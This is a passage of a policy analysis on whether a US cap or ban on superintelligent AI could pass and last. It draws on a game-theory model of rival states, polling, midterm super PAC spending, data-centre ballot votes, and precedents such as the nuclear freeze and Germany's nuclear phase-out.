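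Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to check whether operators were running existing models, which the treaty would allow, or training large new ones. The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council and could gather their own intelligence on each other, so neither would have to trust an international agency.

Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The proposal would also prohibit some research on algorithms. A research team is easier to hide than a data centre because it needs far less equipment. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, and whistleblowers may be scarce where speaking to foreign inspectors could lead to prison. An American official could reasonably worry about a secret Chinese laboratory even while accepting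 that China cannot hide a giant data centre.

It would not be enough for the two leading countries to stop, either. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. To bring hesitant countries into a treaty, they propose offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and threatening sanctions against those that refuse. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

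### A model of two rival states

People who make the security argument usually assume that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a May 2026 paper that had not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show that this is false if governments think losing control of AI would be terrible enough.

The model has two states, one of which may be ahead. Each decides once whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner gains over the loser. When W is 1, defeat is total and the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. If C is 3, catastrophe is three times as far below total defeat as victory is above it.

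A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. A state's expected payoff is therefore:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own AI would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's AI would be safe. Each chance is 0.85 if the state that owns the AI races and 1 if it pauses.

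Racing is tempting because it is faster. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or neither does. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% in one of the paper's settings, where both states have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence would take.

Suppose W is 1 and C is 3. If its rival pauses, a state expects 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33, from racing, so it should pause. If its rival races, the state expects about −0.19 from pausing and about −0.03 from racing, so it should race. Both states would be better off if both paused, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

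For any level of C, the paper gives two conditions for when a state should pause. If its rival pauses, a state should do so too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

Q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, s is 0.85, and B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes the extra speed less valuable.

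The table applies these formulas to two equally capable states. The first three rows use combinations of W and σ from the paper. The last row sets the risk of racing to 5% and keeps the speed advantage of racing the same as in the first row.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
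| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but racing carries a 5% risk | 6.8 | 32.1 |

These numbers are easier to judge as gambles. In the first row, a government with a C of 1.6 would rather lose for certain than accept a 39% chance of catastrophe and a 61% chance of victory. Many governments would presumably refuse that gamble too, so the condition for pausing alongside a trusted rival does not seem hard to meet. A government with a C of 8.9 would refuse even a 10% chance of catastrophe with a 90% chance of victory. That is more cautious, but not absurd if catastrophe means human extinction.

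### The conditions under which the result fails

The model allows for the outcome that American opponents of a pause fear most, in which the United States pauses and China keeps racing. If the United States had a large enough lead to win 88% of the time when both countries made the same choice, and W and σ were as in the first row, it would pause once C reached about 1.4. China would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because racing would be its best chance of catching up. With a C of 2, only China would race, and its chance of winning would rise from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". In the model, the United States still prefers to pause because it would probably win anyway, and safely, but few presidents would want to defend that choice to voters.

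The result also depends on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues justify that figure with surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and with typical estimates of around 5% for extinction alone. These figures are compatible with 15% but don't establish it. The last row of the table assumes that governments believe the risk is 5% and still expect racing to be much faster. A government would then pause alongside its rival only if it would refuse a gamble with a 13% chance of catastrophe and an 87% chance of victory. It would pause while its rival raced only if it would refuse even a 3% chance of catastrophe.

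Each government's beliefs matter, and the model assumes that both assign the same cost to catastrophe. A White House that considers warnings of extinction exaggerated would act as if that cost, the risk or both were low. According to the paper, governments are growing more worried, but much of its evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's order on AI safety and the first international summits. Trump's speech to the United Nations is evidence to the contrary.

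Another problem is that the model's "pause" is very different from a permanent ban. In the model, one state still wins after both pause, with no risk of catastrophe. The payoffs therefore describe a temporary halt that makes superintelligence safe, after which the leading country can expect to win. Under a permanent ban nobody would win, so the leading country would give up more than the model allows for. Self-interest might therefore lead it to accept a conditional ban but reject the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

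Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. In practice, states would make a series of decisions, and might pause at first but race later, once further safety work seemed to bring little benefit. More competitors would probably make a stable moratorium less likely. The model does not let governments choose a middle course, such as doing more safety work while development continues, which is roughly what supporters of mandatory standards want. Presidents facing an election every four years may not do what would be best for their country over decades. The paper also treats verification as a separate problem.

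The paper refutes the claim that rivals must always race. According to the paper, a diplomat would have to change how each government rates the danger, how much the loser could still expect to gain, and whether each trusts the other to stop. It gives little reason to think that Trump or Xi already meets the conditions for not racing.

### Does the China argument persuade voters?

Many of Trump's supporters accept the China argument. In Politico's September poll, nearly half of his voters agreed that the United States should keep ahead in AI even at some risk, and 44% chose a pause. These could be almost entirely different people. If so, a Republican politician who backed a ban would face a divided electorate, with perhaps half of it open to the China argument from the start.

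Voters as a whole seem less receptive. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, most preferred caution to being first, and in its June 2026 survey, most supported shared international standards despite a warning about China. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80% of adults wanted to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). But people who want safety rules and accept some delay may still be unwilling to let China take the lead.

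None of these polls measures how much support for a ban would fall once people heard the China argument, and no pollster appears to have published an experiment that does. A pollster could test this by giving the argument to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves. Asking the same people before and after they hear it would be a poor test, since some would repeat their first answer to seem consistent and others would change it because the pollster seemed to expect that. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 4.4 points, or 6 if weighting reduced precision as much as it apparently did in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Either would be small enough to detect a 10-point fall. The pollster should also vary whether the ban applies only to the United States or to China as well, because the argument is mainly an objection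 to a US-only ban.

The midterm elections are weaker evidence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, who concluded from the results that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". She had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure of a message that helps her industry. But Republicans lost seats across the country for many reasons, and the slogan may work better against a specific bill to stop American companies than it did in an election.

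### The money on each side

Two networks of super PACs, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, dominated spending on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future favours light regulation and wants a single national framework for AI in place of state laws. Public First, founded by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stricter oversight. (It shares its name with the London research firm that conducted Politico's poll.)

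The table gives their results. The spending and election figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which drew on federal election records before the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave about half |
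| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The $125 million is the network's own total for the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing for that period showed $50.3 million raised directly, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Some of the rest may have gone to other parts of the network, which include a nonprofit that can pay for political issue advertisements without naming its donors.

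Other technology donors spent far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million. Leading the Future borrowed Fairshake's method of building a large fund, helping friendly candidates in both parties, and attacking a few opponents to warn the others. It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

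Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent $8 million against him, and he lost the primary in June. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone does not explain his defeat. The result may still have frightened other politicians, who can see that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

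The attack also cost the network donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, decided not to give again.

The network also supported Jay Obernolte in California, calling him a proven leader on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Obernolte later published the draft Great American AI Act, which suggests that the network's donors can tolerate some federal regulation, at least from a lawmaker they trust.

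### Did the spending work?

Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but these rates are a poor measure of their influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won without help. The Intercept analysed election filings and found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to a summary by HR NEWS. Advertising can make more difference in primaries because fewer people vote and many candidates are little known.

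The industry's network did badly when it took risks. It and a closely linked group, Building the Future, backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, in the last weeks of the campaign. Miller and colleagues put the total spent at $4.8 million, while NDTV Profit puts it at more than $4.1 million. She lost in a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, two Republicans backed by American Mission, also lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

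Public First's successes included House wins for Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her primary in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in support from the network. Several Republicans it supported lost. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who also lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

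Democrats had a good year, so it is hard to know how many of these candidates won because of AI or the money. The winners may also disappoint their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming Republican governor, who then supported state rules that its funders oppose.

Opponents of a ban do not need to win many elections, because the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto make it fairly easy to block a bill. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote requirement and advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will now fear voters more than the industry's money. He may be right about safety rules, which most voters say they want, but voting for a ban would be a bigger risk, and members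 could vote for milder rules instead.

### Which companies want rules

Companies and their leaders are divided. Meta set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, fund the campaign for light federal rules. Anthropic funds the campaign for stricter ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its president helped fund Leading the Future but its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call.

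Anthropic's support for regulation may be sincere and also serve its interests, since rules cost a company that already spends heavily on safety less than they cost a new competitor. Calling for slower development is also different from calling for a ban, because Anthropic could accept a slower pace for everyone and still build superintelligence eventually.

No leading AI company appears to have endorsed a ban, although some employees have. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used reasoning similar to that of ban supporters when he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path" and build technology that gives people more power over their lives. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted his essay with a call for Congress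 to ban superintelligence.

Supporters of a ban have no ally with as much money as either network. The Future of Life Institute budgeted up to $8 million for its advertising campaign, while the two networks together spent at least $117 million on candidates and causes opposed to a ban or in favor of weaker measures.

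## Whether support would last for decades

A cap on AI would have to survive several elections and probably several presidents. Its supporters need either voters who keep caring about the issue or a law that stays in force after voters stop thinking about it.

### How much AI mattered in the November election

According to a widely quoted figure, 56% of voters in the 2026 midterms called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the figure only to "one exit poll", while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* attributes it to NBC. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* splits it into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners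 in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result, "over half".

NBC and CBS were probably reporting the same interviews. A consortium of news companies pays the research firm SSRS to run a single exit poll, the Voter Poll, which had more than 79,000 respondents in 2026 (Correio Braziliense, *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições*, 2026). SSRS combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before election day (Edwards-Levy, *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, 2025). No campaign group sponsored the poll, so there is little reason to suspect a slanted question.

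It is less clear what voters thought they were rating. Engadget describes the factor as "AI and data centers", CBS News as "AI data centers", and Nazzaro and Frazin as data centres alone. If either of the last two is closer to the question's wording, the 56% mostly measures concern about data centres.

Voters could also call as many issues a major factor as they liked. Roughly nine in ten said government corruption was one, and about as many said the cost of living was, according to CBS News (2026). Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that more than half called corruption "crucial", over twice the share who said the same of data centres.

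Asked to choose a single issue from a list, 39% of voters chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). The figures add up to 100%, so AI was evidently not on the list, and the question doesn't show whether any voters would have chosen it.

A question with no list avoids this problem. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) shows that many named the economy or the government in 2026. AI Impacts reported that fewer than 1% of Americans put AI first in 2023. That share has probably risen since, but it still seems small, since only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues in the poll from around June 2026.

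People can care a lot about AI without making it their top concern. Half of the 5,062 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. A similar share (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs, and many more (74%) were very concerned about petrol and energy prices.

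There is little sign that AI made many voters switch parties. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

### What the votes on data centres show

Reports of how many local measures against data centres passed on 3 November range from 33 to 44, but the lower figure was a partial count. Early the next morning, Engadget reported that 33 of 45 measures had passed, one had failed, six more were ahead and five had no results. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later gave the total as 44, which matches Engadget's count if all eleven outstanding measures passed.

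The safest figure for the local measures of 3 November seems to be that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 out of 41. It comes from the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which was written after officials had counted every measure. Other totals probably differ because they include different votes. For example, WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) counts votes to recall officials who had supported data centres, and Ballotpedia's "at least 50" covers all of 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*.

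Many of these measures were much milder than a ban. The National Law Review notes that several applied only to sites using more than 25 megawatts, or lasted only 180 days. But the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. One Kansas measure bans the data centres that use the most water for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

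These large majorities are weak evidence of support for banning superintelligence. WVXU's reporter found that Ohioans were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. These concerns would also apply to a data centre that ran only harmless software.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views of data centres in their own words. They mentioned the environment most often (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and its industry (13%) and utility costs (10%). When Quinnipiac University offered opponents a list of reasons, 72% chose electricity costs. Electricity costs may therefore matter less than the Quinnipiac figure suggests, but few people volunteered AI itself.

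A town also gives up little by refusing a data centre, because its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere, while a national cap would deny everyone whatever benefits more powerful systems might bring. Harwood, North Dakota, the one town that rejected a restriction, had more to lose. Work on a large data centre had already begun there, and a councillor thought the company might try to remove its site from the city, which could have cost Harwood tax revenue. About three-quarters of voters opposed the measure, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*. The vote is weak evidence, though, because Harwood has only 800 people and the man who proposed the measure also blamed the ballot's wording for the result.

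The local votes have done little to slow AI. The Tom's Hardware article *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027.

Campaigners for a ban may still find some opponents of data centres willing to listen to a broader argument about AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. The votes also show that residents can defeat a rich industry over a local issue.

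### Why a law can reduce its own support

If Congress passed a cap, polls might soon show less demand for restricting AI, even if nobody had changed their mind. Christopher Wlezien explained why in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), a study of how Americans' views on public spending respond to actual spending.

A thermostat calls for heat only while the room is colder than its setting. Wlezien argued that people answer questions about wanting "more" or "less" of a policy in the same way:

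R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy that someone wants, P is the amount they think they have, and R, their demand for more, is P* minus P. On a scale of AI regulation from 0 (none) to 10 (a ban on anything stronger than today's systems), a voter who wants a 6 and believes the current level is 1 has an R of 5, so she tells pollsters she wants much more regulation. If Congress passes standards at level 6, her R falls to zero. If it passes a cap at level 9, her R is −3 and she wants less regulation, although her ideal is still 6.

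American support for higher defence spending, for example, fell sharply in the early 1980s. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, more than half of respondents in 1980 thought the country spent too little on the military. By 1982, after spending had begun to rise quickly, fewer than a third did.

A fall in demand for more regulation would threaten a cap only if the cap were stricter than voters wanted, because satisfied voters have no reason to seek its repeal. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey preferred standards to a halt on all stronger AI, so pressure to relax such a halt could start soon after it passed. A ban on superintelligence alone might be closer to their preference.

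If researchers kept finding ways to build better systems during the decades a cap was in force, the gap between what companies could build and what the law allowed would grow every year. Voters might then feel that the cap was getting stricter even if its text never changed. New evidence of danger could offset this by raising P*.

Current polls may also exaggerate how much regulation people would want under a different government. In 2026 the president rejected binding limits on AI, so regulation was light. Under a president who regulated the industry heavily, some of the people now asking for more rules would probably stop. But Wlezien's theory assumes that people notice what the government does, and many might not notice a technical rule about training runs.

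### What happens when attention fades

People can also stop thinking about a problem without changing their opinion of it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which most people don't notice a problem for some time, until a dramatic event alarms them and makes them eager to solve it. As they gradually realise how much a solution would cost, they lose interest and turn to another issue.

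Terrorism is an extreme case of public concern fading. In the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's top problem. In August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem harms only a minority, when its causes benefit many other people, and when it isn't exciting enough to hold public interest. Superintelligence hasn't harmed anyone yet, and many people benefit from the industry trying to build it. But machines that might escape human control are more exciting than most subjects of legislation, which could keep them in the news for longer.

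The national debt may be a better guide than terrorism because, like superintelligent AI, it is a gradual problem whose worst effects lie in the future. When The Center Square asked 2,527 registered voters in an October poll to choose their top three issues from a list of 21, 46% chose inflation and 13% chose the debt and government spending, in a year when the federal government borrowed about $2 trillion. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, said that everyone feels rising prices, while the debt is more abstract and people "don't think about [such issues] in their daily lives". Superintelligent AI is also abstract and remote from daily life, because it does not exist yet.

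Downs pointed out that governments create agencies and programmes during brief periods of public attention, and that these often keep working after the public has lost interest. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and the department outlasted the fear that led to it. Supporters of a cap might therefore need close public attention for only a year or two, long enough to pass a law and set up the agency that enforces it.

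If the public stopped paying attention after a ban passed, AI companies could keep asking lawmakers for exemptions, a smaller enforcement budget or a higher threshold, and few voters would notice if they succeeded.

### Whether voters would follow their leaders

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how people form opinions from the arguments they hear. They tend to accept arguments from politicians they trust and resist those from the other side. The people who follow politics most closely are therefore the most likely to adopt a view that leaders of both parties share, but they follow their own side when the leaders disagree. Zaller found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. As leaders began to disagree about the war, attentive liberals turned against it while attentive conservatives continued to support it.

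In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated interviews with the same people to see whether their policy views or their candidate preferences came first. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. When voters learned the candidates' positions, few switched candidates, and many adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

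In September, 63% of Republican voters backed the Sanders–Casar bill, but most had probably heard little about it from Republican leaders. Zaller's theory implies that if Trump attacked the bill repeatedly, support would fall first among Republicans who follow politics closely. Democratic support might rise in response, so overall support could stay the same while the chance of a lasting law declined.

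The fight over data centres shows that leaders' influence over voters has limits. Trump promoted data centres and said that people who did not want one could live in "squalor". Yet in a survey described by The Conversation, 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats opposed having one in their community. Some Republican politicians followed the voters instead. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", later promised to stop issuing permits for data centres.

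People can't judge superintelligence from experience the way they can judge a local data centre by its noise and their electricity bills. They are therefore more likely to rely on politicians and experts, and a partisan split over a ban could become wider than the one over data centres.

Lenz's research is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that the issue won votes. The Conversation's researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But they interviewed each person only once. This opposition may have attracted some people to Democratic candidates, while others may have picked it up from candidates they already liked.

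By the same logic, a Republican president who backed a treaty with China could create support for a cap among Republican voters.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had many of the strengths of today's movement. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, provided each could verify the other's compliance. National polls usually found about 70% in favour. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, demonstrated in New York. That autumn, voters approved freeze resolutions in nine of the ten states that held statewide votes on them.

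Congress never passed a nuclear freeze. The House approved a non-binding resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one by 58 to 40 in October. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. The movement then received much less attention. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev eventually agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed.

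Like the nuclear freeze, an AI cap concerns a possible catastrophe and requires a rival power's cooperation. Support for the freeze dropped sharply when pollsters suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up stronger, and similar arguments about China could reduce support for a cap. In both cases, voters also had other priorities when they chose a president.

A cap is harder to defend than the nuclear freeze in one respect, because the danger of superintelligence is still a prediction, whereas everyone knew what nuclear weapons could do after the United States used them in 1945. But the freeze would have restricted the government's own weapons, which the president considered essential to national security. A cap would mainly restrict private companies, and Americans are used to the government regulating those.

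### Human cloning

Support for banning human cloning has been broader and lasted longer. In 2001, four years after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, 88% of Americans told Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. The share has stayed around 80% or higher in most later Gallup surveys. Yet no federal law specifically bans reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else.

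Lawmakers mostly agreed that nobody should clone a baby, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The House voted to ban both in 2001, by 265 to 162, and again in 2003. Many senators would accept only a ban on cloning babies, because they hoped research on cloned embryos would lead to new treatments. Opponents of embryo research refused to support a law that permitted it, and neither side could get its version through the Senate.

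Supporters of an AI ban could deadlock in the same way. Many people who object to superintelligence want companies to keep improving AI for medicine. Some supporters of a superintelligence ban might vote against the Sanders–Casar bill because of its pause and its limits on precursors, while others might consider a ban without those provisions too easy to evade.

The United States has no federal ban on human cloning, but nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Some states forbid it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over it, and animal experiments suggest that it would be dangerous for mother and child. There is also little money to be made from it. Superintelligence could be extremely profitable, so without a law, companies would be much less likely to hold back from building it.

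### The yearly clause on embryo editing

Congress has been more effective at stopping doctors from creating babies with edited genes, though it has never passed a permanent ban. In December 2015 it added a clause to the annual budget that bars the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy using an embryo with heritable gene edits. A clinical trial needs the FDA's permission, so the clause makes a legal trial impossible. Congress has repeatedly renewed the clause.

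Public opinion doesn't explain this success. In a 2016 poll by the health news site STAT and Harvard, 65% thought that editing unborn babies' genes to reduce the risk of serious disease should be illegal. Two years later, 72% told Pew that it was appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. The questions differed, but the results don't suggest a settled majority for banning all inherited changes.

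The clause survives mostly because keeping it is easier than removing it. Lawmakers usually start with the previous year's budget text, and when they can't agree on a new budget, they tend to extend the old one with its conditions. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft, but the full committee, which Democrats controlled, put it back within weeks. Members had reason to be cautious, because a few months earlier the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos.

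Since 1996, under presidents of both parties, Congress has used its annual budget to forbid federal funding of research that destroys human embryos. This suggests that restrictions renewed in each annual budget can last for decades.

Supporters of a conditional ban on superintelligence may like this model because Congress can reconsider the evidence every year. But developers do not currently need the US government's permission to train an AI model, so there is no approval for a budget clause to block. Congress would first have to pass a licensing law. The clause on embryo editing also affects a small number of scientists, clinics and families, who can spend far less on politics than AI companies can. Congress could also end a ban of this kind by leaving the clause out of the budget.

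### Germany's nuclear phase-out

German politicians agreed to phase out nuclear power and completed the phase-out even after the public turned against it. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed the first phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. At the time, large majorities of Germans supported leaving nuclear power, and in June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

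Germany's promise to close its nuclear reactors became harder to keep when Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine. In August 2022 only 15% of Germans wanted to close the last reactors on schedule, according to the broadcaster ARD's monthly poll, while 41% wanted to keep them running for a few more months and another 41% for longer than that. The government delayed the closure by three and a half months. When the last three reactors shut down on 15 April 2023, 59% of Germans thought it was the wrong decision and 34% thought it was the right one.

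The law survived partly because the Greens were in government and had opposed nuclear power since they were founded. The operators had also spent more than a decade preparing to leave nuclear power. They had closed most of their plants, planned for staff to go and stopped ordering fuel. The government had agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation, which settled their lawsuits.

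Opinion on an AI cap could change in a similar way if its drawbacks became obvious, for example if another country used more powerful AI to cure a common cancer. The cap would be easier to reverse than the phase-out, because companies would still have their chips and could resume large training runs fairly quickly, whereas a dismantled reactor can't be switched on again. Germans also had other sources of electricity after the phase-out, but there is no obvious substitute for whatever superintelligence might have provided.

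### What helps a restriction last

The table compares the precedents with a possible cap. Four cases are too few to prove which features matter most, and the two restrictions that became law did not have all of them.

| | Stays in force by default | Organised losers | Visible harm | Agreement between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Never became law | Defence industry, military | Bombings of 1945 | Weak |
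| Cloning ban | Never became law federally | Researchers, patient groups | Failed animal cloning | On babies, not on research |
| Embryo-editing clause | In practice, through yearly renewal | Few | Births in China in 2018 | Strong enough for renewal |
| German phase-out | Yes | Power companies, later compensated | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Strong in 2011, weak by 2022 |
| Cap on AI | Depends on the law | AI companies and investors | Escaped agents, but no superintelligence | Weak in Congress |

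A permanent ban would stay in force by default, which seems especially valuable because the law could survive without constant public pressure. The Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto make a ban hard to pass, but they would also make it hard to repeal. But the Sanders–Casar pause would end once a new department was ready, so its supporters would have to win another political fight to extend it. A hostile president could still weaken a permanent ban by failing to enforce it.

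Support for a ban is also more likely to last if few organised groups lose from it, which is an argument for acting early. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep selling their current products. Once a company is close to building superintelligence, its investors, employees and perhaps military customers will stand to lose a great deal from a ban. The industry's election spending shows that it is already powerful. Compensating companies, as Germany did with its power companies, might reduce resistance, but paying AI investors for the profits they expected from superintelligence could cost vastly more.

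Visible harm can bring a restriction back to public attention, as the births of gene-edited babies in China did for embryo editing. An effective cap would prevent the harm that justified it, and after ten years without that harm, many voters might conclude that the danger had never been real. Smaller accidents with permitted systems could remind voters of the danger, but could equally persuade them to support better safety rules for those systems instead.

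Agreement between the parties protects a law when power changes hands, and it gives voters on both sides leaders who will defend the law. The lack of such agreement is a cap's greatest weakness at present, since its backers in Congress are on the left. A milder measure, Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, has made more progress. Crowell & Moring report that it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power could outlast the current alarm about AI, but whether it ever stopped anyone from building superintelligence would depend on the commerce secretary at the time.
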